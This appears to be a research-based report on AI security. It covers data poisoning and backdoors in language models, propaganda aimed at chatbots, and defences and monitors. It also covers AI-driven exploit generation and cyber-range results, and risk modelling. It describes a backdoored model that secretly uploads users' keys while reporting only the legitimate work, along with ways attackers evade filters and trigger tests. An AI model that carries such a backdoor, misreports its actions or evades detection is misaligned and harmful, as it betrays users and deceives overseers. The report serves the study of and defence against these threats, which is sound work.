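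The top row seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but its documents were only about an eighth as long as theirs. The 2,500 documents in the next row are a fairer comparison because they contain roughly as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250, and they still had almost no effect. A harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need far more poisoned data than gibberish output does.

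It is less clear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for this behaviour. Hu and colleagues also put 50,000 documents with the rare string into training sets that grew with the model. The attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and when they repeated another set-up three times, the results ranged from 24% to 84%, so these runs can't settle the question. Larger models were clearly more vulnerable when the training data was held fixed. The success rate of the file-path attack with 500,000 documents rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.

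Fine-tuning experiments give firmer support for measuring poisoned data by the number of examples instead of their percentage. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the publisher of a free model. Once the system date reaches 2026, the model still does what the user asked, but it also uploads the user's passwords or keys to the attacker and reports only the legitimate work. The researchers trained 161 versions with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. No version acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

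When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, most models that had acquired the backdoor also produced the backdoor behavior without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

The "near-constant number" therefore seems to describe a given behaviour under a given training method well. The figure of 250 comes from one such combination, so a provider should not use it as a general safety limit.

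### False answers without a trigger

A false medical claim can do harm without any trigger, because patients may ask about the subject on their own. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models made more harmful medical errors. Futurism reports that in one test, about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, making up one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The increase is modest for any one user but could matter across millions of conversations. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system that took part in the work, standard open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

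Later training may remove some effects of this kind. Graf and colleagues planted texts that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred statement. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. The figure was 71.5% with 0.1% poison and 63.7% with 0.001%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the two poisoned models fell to 54.0% and 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean one. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived similar training, and the reason for the difference is not clear.

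### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some people think Russia is already trying to poison chatbots. Pravda, a group of about 150 websites, republishes material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called this "LLM grooming".

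The following month, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

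Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, from Britain and Switzerland, and repeated them to allow for randomness. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Almost all the citations were in answers about obscure details that few other sources covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and think they explain the citations better than a successful campaign does.

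The two audits are hard to compare because only five of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked came from NewsGuard's set. They asked each question 32 times, but with so few questions, the 5% figure depends heavily on which ones they picked. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as false. The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked claims separately, but Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or coding rules, so outsiders cannot check how it classified the answers.

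The data-void and grooming explanations are also compatible, as Lawfare points out. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that has published millions of articles will fill many gaps without aiming at them. The data-void explanation convincingly explains when chatbots cite these sites, but less convincingly what the publishers intend.

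Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. A chatbot connected to a search engine reads web pages when a user asks a question, so a link to Pravda shows only that the search found the site. Planting pages for a search to find can be very effective on a narrow subject. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question controlled over 90% of a retrieval system's answers. To test for poisoned training data, researchers would have to switch off the search and, ideally, compare the model with one trained without the Pravda sites.

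The difference affects the remedy, because a search engine can drop a bad site in a day, while a provider might have to retrain a poisoned model. Pravda content could plausibly enter training data through Wikipedia, where contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

### Defences and what they miss

**Provenance** means keeping track of where data came from and whether it has changed. A dataset's maintainer can publish a digital fingerprint of every image, so that a developer's software rejects any image that no longer matches. This would stop the expired-domain attack, but it would also reject images that their owners have harmlessly resized. It would not catch content that was malicious when the maintainer first recorded it.

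A developer can also exclude sources it distrusts. The training data for the language model *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But propaganda also appears on other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist of known outlets missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda narratives. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, or removing comments before training. This would block the route they studied, but the model would also lose useful discussions.

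**Filtering** examines the text itself. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but also 93% of the pages with ordinary comments. The filters targeted low-quality text, and the planted comments were hardly worse than the text around them.

Even an accurate filter would mostly flag harmless documents, because poisoned ones are so rare. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 10 million documents to find 248 poisoned ones, far too many for people to check. The developer could delete everything flagged, but an attacker who knew the catch rate could plant 25,000 documents and expect 250 to get through. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents would be especially hard to catch, because they looked like ordinary technical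 notes.

**Deduplication** removes repeated documents, so it helps against an attacker who posts one text thousands of times. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, where each comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poison in 50 styles on 10,000 topics, which left few exact copies to remove. Rewriting the training text with another model works better against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, as expected of a method meant to keep the meaning.

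**Testing for triggers** happens after training. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 triggers just three tokens long. Pallakonda and colleagues found a partial solution. When they made a poisoned model choose its words more randomly, it sometimes issued the malicious command without the trigger, in one case on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. An attacker can make this test less sensitive through extra training that penalises such leaks, which reduced the rate to about 0.7%. The tester must also be able to recognise a malicious command.

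Comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way also exposed the backdoor, but few users could train the clean model. Benchmarks of knowledge, skill and safety showed nothing unusual.

Because poison may get past all of this, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, much as designers do against prompt injection. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, but every attack in the test used the same command. Such a monitor cannot help when the harm is in the answer itself. Wrong advice about a vaccine involves no suspicious command, so detecting it requires medical knowledge. Alber's team is developing a tool that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established biomedical facts.

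## AI-driven exploit generation

In exploit generation, the weakness is in ordinary software, such as a web browser or an operating system, rather than in the AI model. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.

Many vulnerabilities do little harm by themselves. Turning one into an exploit for well-defended software used to take a specialist days or weeks, and until spring 2026 AI models almost always failed at it.

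### From flaw to working attack

An attacker first has to find a flaw. A large program can have millions of lines of code, and the flaw may be one missing check on the size of a piece of data. Security researchers have long automated part of the search with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and detect crashes. Fuzzers tend to miss flaws that only a very unusual input triggers, and those that cause no crash, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. A language model can read the code, infer what it is supposed to do, and look for places where it does something else.

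The attacker then has to confirm that the flaw is real, because a suspicious line of code is often harmless when another part of the program blocks the dangerous input. For errors in how a program uses memory, a checking tool can do this almost automatically. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, mention 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported, all of which proved genuine. No such tool exists for flaws in a program's logic, so confirming those takes more judgement.

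A confirmed flaw may only let the attacker crash the program. The next step is to turn it into a limited form of control, which specialists call a primitive, such as the ability to read or change a small piece of memory that should be inaccessible.

One primitive is rarely enough to get through the several layers of defence in modern software, so attackers combine flaws into a chain. For example, an operating system places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite a location doesn't know what is there without a second flaw that reveals the layout. Browsers also confine each web page to a "sandbox", so an attacker who has taken over the page needs further flaws to reach the rest of the computer.

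Finally, the attacker has to make the chain reliable. An exploit that works one time in five may crash the target the other four times and alert its owner, and with some targets the attacker gets only one attempt.

A small number of experts used to do the work of gaining control, combining flaws and making an exploit reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model announced in April 2026, can do all of it in some cases. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model also produced nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, but they only worked for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. In several thousand scans, the model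 also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not get past the system's other defences to exploit any of them.

### Early measurements

In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities by itself, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. The researchers had given it a public description of each vulnerability, so the result is weak evidence of GPT-4's ability to find them. In the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built defensive systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

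The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these abilities since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

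AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. If that length doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time d at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is unknown because the tests included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

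### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

The best-known result concerns a set of vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

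Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had already fixed the flaws used in the 181 exploits, and some of the exploits probably used the same flaws as others. The test program also imitated only part of the browser and left out the sandbox. The result therefore doesn't amount to 181 ways to break into a Firefox user's computer, but the increase from 2 to 181 still shows a very large improvement at the stage where earlier models got stuck.

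Other tests show the same pattern. The table includes only complete successes, in which the model took full control of the program or ran code that the program's security should have blocked.

| Test | Material | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Known flaws in the JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |
| Anthropic's crash test | About 7,000 entry points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
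| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other software | 15 | 157 |

In the crash test, Anthropic's researchers gave the models fully patched software and graded the worst failure they could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to a complete takeover. Opus 4.6 reached the middle level once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs. Mythos Preview succeeded at only one in 700 entry points, but an attacker can run the search on thousands of them and keep the few that work.

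Academic researchers built the two benchmarks at the bottom of the table, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on them. ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 abilities on five levels and checks each one automatically. It repeats the more advanced exploits with different memory layouts, so an exploit that depends on a lucky guess fails. Most models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's sandbox. In one case it built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits depended on chance. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, and another expert had discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

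Mythos Preview succeeded on about half of the flaws in ExploitBench with the software's defences on, but on only 17% of those in ExploitGym, even though the defences were off. The selection of flaws explains part of the difference. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected an attacker could exploit fully, while ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws can be fully exploited. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of those that can. It also had only one two-hour attempt at each flaw in ExploitGym, but up to six attempts in ExploitBench.

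A third benchmark, Anthropic's own, measures how much simulated money models can steal from copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount stolen has recently doubled every 0.7 months, but one large contract can greatly change a trend based on only 12.

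Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This experiment is the most worrying one for ordinary computer users because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and many computers go without the fix for weeks or years.

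Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and note that the same improvements make the model better at repairing software. If they are right, a provider cannot easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one, and other companies are likely to produce similar abilities just by improving their models' coding.

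### Finding flaws compared with exploiting them

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting Mythos Preview as exceptional, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was clearly ahead of the trend, though by an uncertain amount.

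The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Outside experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed with its severity ratings in 89% of cases. Mozilla has fixed 271 Firefox flaws found with the model and considered it as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw.

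Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. Epoch AI points out that spending on the search for vulnerabilities had also risen sharply, because Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million worth of free model use. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. This is only one unusually well-checked project, but the result supports Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding them may be that it can test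 a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which saves people from investigating false alarms.

Finding flaws is also cheap, though not as cheap as the best examples suggest. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about 1,000 runs cost nearly $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. A government or a large criminal group could easily afford $20,000.

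### Attacks on whole networks

Breaking into one program is only part of an attack on a company. The attacker also has to find out what else is on the network, steal passwords, and move from one computer to another. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

AISI's range The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending either network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

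AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from security specialists. The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, and has stronger protections and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

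On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier ranges.

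Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
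- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal services directly, without first breaking into the computers facing the outside.

The last point means that the test is better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it would get in. The others make the network easier to attack than a well-run real one. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could also improve the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for estimating the risk from criminals.

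### Rivals and open-weight models

Anthropic's lead was short. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI found a larger gap than some early comparisons, which had used either the weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that both models nearly completed. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the earlier trend and Mythos Preview about seven.

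Some large developers still lagged behind on a test by the security company Irregular, in which a model has to complete a whole attack. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Google and Meta may have improved since then, and the results of GPT-6.2 Astra show how quickly such a ranking can go out of date. RUSI, a British defence research institute, says that 360 Digital Security Group in China has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities.

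Open-weight models matter more for crime because an attacker can run them without a provider's safeguards or monitoring. The security start-up AISLE says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency made a similar point and warned that defenders could no longer assume hostile groups would be many months behind the best models.

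This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because AISLE already knew which flaws it was looking for, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program. The evidence also concerns only finding flaws, which older models were already good at, and not the harder work of writing exploits. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If these include open-weight models, safeguards at the big providers will do little to stop criminals from using AI to develop exploits.

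### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025, Anthropic described what was reportedly the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. According to TechRadar's summary, Chinese attackers had AI agents carry out 80–90% of the operations, including choosing valuable targets, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and collecting passwords. People stepped in fewer than seven times, at critical decisions. The percentage is hard to interpret because an agent that tries 1,000 passwords performs many operations that need no skill. Still, a small team that no longer has to do this work can attack more organisations.

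Anthropic also reported that criminals with little technical knowledge had used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals sold versions of it for $400 to $1,200.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using software that directs groups of AI agents and was designed to help companies test their own security. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best known of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the Canadian government and a UK government department have also suffered AI-assisted attacks.

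Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has found programs of this kind on 8,105 internet-connected computers. Some may belong to legitimate testers.

These attacks mostly involved no exploit generation. The NCSC said the agents were getting in through leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs. Attackers who can get in this way have no reason to pay for a new exploit. The rise is therefore good evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent, but weak evidence of how many criminals can use AI to write exploits.

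Other NCSC figures support this. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: through a flaw in a public-facing application, through a remote-access service, through a deceptive message, or through misuse of a real account. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the combined figure but not the share for each. Better exploits would mainly help attackers with the first two.

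By early November, British officials had seen a surge in the number of vulnerabilities that companies found and fixed, but no matching rise in exploitation. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. But attackers may not have needed the new flaws yet, or some attacks may have gone undetected, since victims can take months to notice a careful intrusion.

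### Patching delays and old devices

Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers and users are in a race. The length of time for which a computer is exposed is roughly:

days until the owner installs the fix − days until an attacker has a working exploit

If a company takes 30 days to install a fix and an attacker needs 14 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and the company would have to install the fix within 17 days to be as safe as before. The laboratory results make such a change plausible, since work that took skilled researchers days or weeks now takes a model less than a day. But those results measure only the time needed to write an exploit, and a criminal also has to choose victims and reach them.

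The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". Automatic updates make this easy for a phone or an office laptop, but a hospital or a bank often has to test an update first, because a faulty one could stop its systems working. The NCSC also says that organisations should replace unsupported systems, which no longer receive updates, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. After the Zero Energy result, it advised taking systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them. Following this advice is expensive for the energy industry, where old control systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet still run important equipment.

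Finding more flaws can make owners of old devices less safe. When a model finds a flaw in a current product, the maker can fix it. But if the same flaw exists in a version the maker abandoned ten years ago, attackers can learn about it from the fix, which does not protect people who still use that version.

### The head start from restricted access

Anthropic tried to give defenders an advantage by limiting who could use Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could search their own products and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

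This is a sensible way to release a dangerous tool, since a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. But repairs were slow. When Anthropic announced the project, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. The lead over rivals lasted weeks or months, but checking reports, fixing flaws and installing updates takes longer.

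Restricting access also left out most defenders. A regional hospital benefits from fixes to the software it buys, but it could not use Mythos Preview to search for mistakes in its own network. Anthropic widened access in October 2026 by introducing three levels for security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked, including access to the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

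Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, although attackers may have the advantage at first. They compare language models to fuzzers, which some people feared would mainly help attackers but which became a standard way to make software safer. Defenders can find and remove flaws in their code before they release it. They also have access to the source code and can fix a whole class of mistakes at once.

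The comparison with fuzzers is only partly convincing. Fuzzers found crashes, but attackers still needed experts to turn them into exploits, and the shortage of experts gave defenders time. A model that does both jobs removes that delay, so the transition could be much more disruptive this time, even if the long-term outcome is the same.

David Chismon of the NCSC also thinks that attackers will gain more in the short term, mainly because they risk little when an agent makes a mistake, and less because of the models' abilities. An attacker can let an agent try anything, but a defender whose agent disconnects the wrong server may shut down the company it is meant to protect. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he recommends automating the least risky tasks first, such as advising a human, and calls for research on proving that an action is safe before an agent takes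 it.

Defenders have some advantages for now. The agents that criminals use are easy to detect because they test so many possibilities in quick succession, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish between defences that make an attack impossible without a further flaw, such as random memory layouts, and those that only make it tedious. The first kind should keep much of its value, but the second depends on attackers losing patience, and a model can repeat a dull task thousands of times.

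According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. This is probably true of this autumn's attacks, and it is encouraging for organisations that have not yet done the basics. It is less reassuring about future attacks, because attackers choose the easiest targets first and the attacks so far came mostly from cheap tools. Zero Energy had many of the protections that the NCSC recommends but no team watching for intruders, and two models got through every time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, stressed that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, but many smaller organisations do not have one.

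## Modelling how automated exploits scale an attack

Cyber ranges test whether an AI model can break into a network, but they don't measure how much more damage criminals would do with its help. To estimate that, an analyst has to turn a category such as exploit generation into a risk scenario, which describes a path from a source of risk to a harm, and quantify each part of the path. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call this risk modelling. They treat a capability score as only one input, because it leaves out who would attack, whom they would target and how they would use the capability to cause harm.

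*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This is easier for a reactor, whose parts engineers know, than for a general-purpose model, which people can misuse in ways nobody has listed.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, made one of the first attempts to model AI risk quantitatively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method: choose scenarios, break each into measurable factors, estimate the harm without AI, pick benchmarks, ask experts how AI would change each factor, and simulate the total. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025),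 applies the method to cyberattacks.

### From a category to a formula

Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. For actors, the SaferAI team used a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, the middle is about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the highest is the top unit of a leading state. Combining the actors with lists of targets and methods gave 560 possible scenarios. The team kept those that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, then removed near-duplicates, leaving nine.

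Murray and colleagues then divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving from one computer to another. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with success chances of 0.3 and 0.4, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 0.58.

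The expected yearly harm from a scenario is:

H = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

- N is the number of actors who attempt this kind of attack.
- A is the number of attempts each actor makes in a year.
- p₁ to pₙ are the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.
- D is the average damage from a successful attack.

Suppose criminal groups break into small companies through flaws in their websites and install ransomware. All the numbers in this table are invented.

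| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Chance of getting in through a flaw | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
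| Expected yearly harm | $120 million | about $907 million | 7.56 |

Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year. The probabilities of success at the four steps multiply to 0.06, so 120 attempts succeed and cost the victims $120 million. With AI, the groups make 6,000 attempts and the probabilities multiply to 0.126, so 756 attempts succeed, at $1.2 million each, for a total of about $907 million. The total harm grows more than sevenfold because attempts triple, the success rate roughly doubles and the cost of each success rises by 20%.

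Defenders can also use the formula to choose what to work on. Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the total harm, so the best step for a company to target is the one where it can do this at the lowest cost. AI can help attackers most at steps where they often fail. A step that already works 90% of the time can improve by only a ninth, whereas one that works 40% of the time could become two and a half times as likely to succeed.

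### Getting the numbers

Murray and colleagues filled in the "without AI" column, which is the baseline, from incident reports, law-enforcement data and security companies' statistics, and had a cybersecurity specialist review each scenario. To check this process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but the test was run only once.

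The "with AI" column is harder to fill in because hardly any data links a model's abilities to real losses. The team therefore used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, the team picked about five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. For each task, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at that step of the attack if it used an AI model that could reliably solve the task but nothing harder.

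Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium businesses. Each answer included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers. The process took weeks or months because one scenario needed about 50 answers from each expert.

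For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the people with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The spread of results over many runs shows how uncertain the expected yearly harm is. Using one expert per run avoids mixing an optimist's estimates with a pessimist's.

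### What the nine models found

The table shows whether the AI of October 2025 raised or lowered the expected harm in each scenario.

| Actor | Target and method | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Smaller firms: deceptive emails that redirect invoice payments | Higher |
| Very small group | Organisations with sensitive data: theft and extortion using bought passwords | Higher |
| Very small group | Smaller firms: deceptive emails that steal passwords for resale | Higher |
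| Crime syndicate | Banks and online companies: floods of traffic that shut down a service | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Smaller firms: ransomware through a flaw in a web application | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Large companies: ransomware through a flaw in a web application | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Regional power company: sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Major power company: sabotage | Higher |
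| Top state unit | Weapons maker: espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

The two decreases are probably not real. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline allows for a small chance of a very large loss and the new range leaves it out, the average falls even if AI has made no difference. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible for a weak model.

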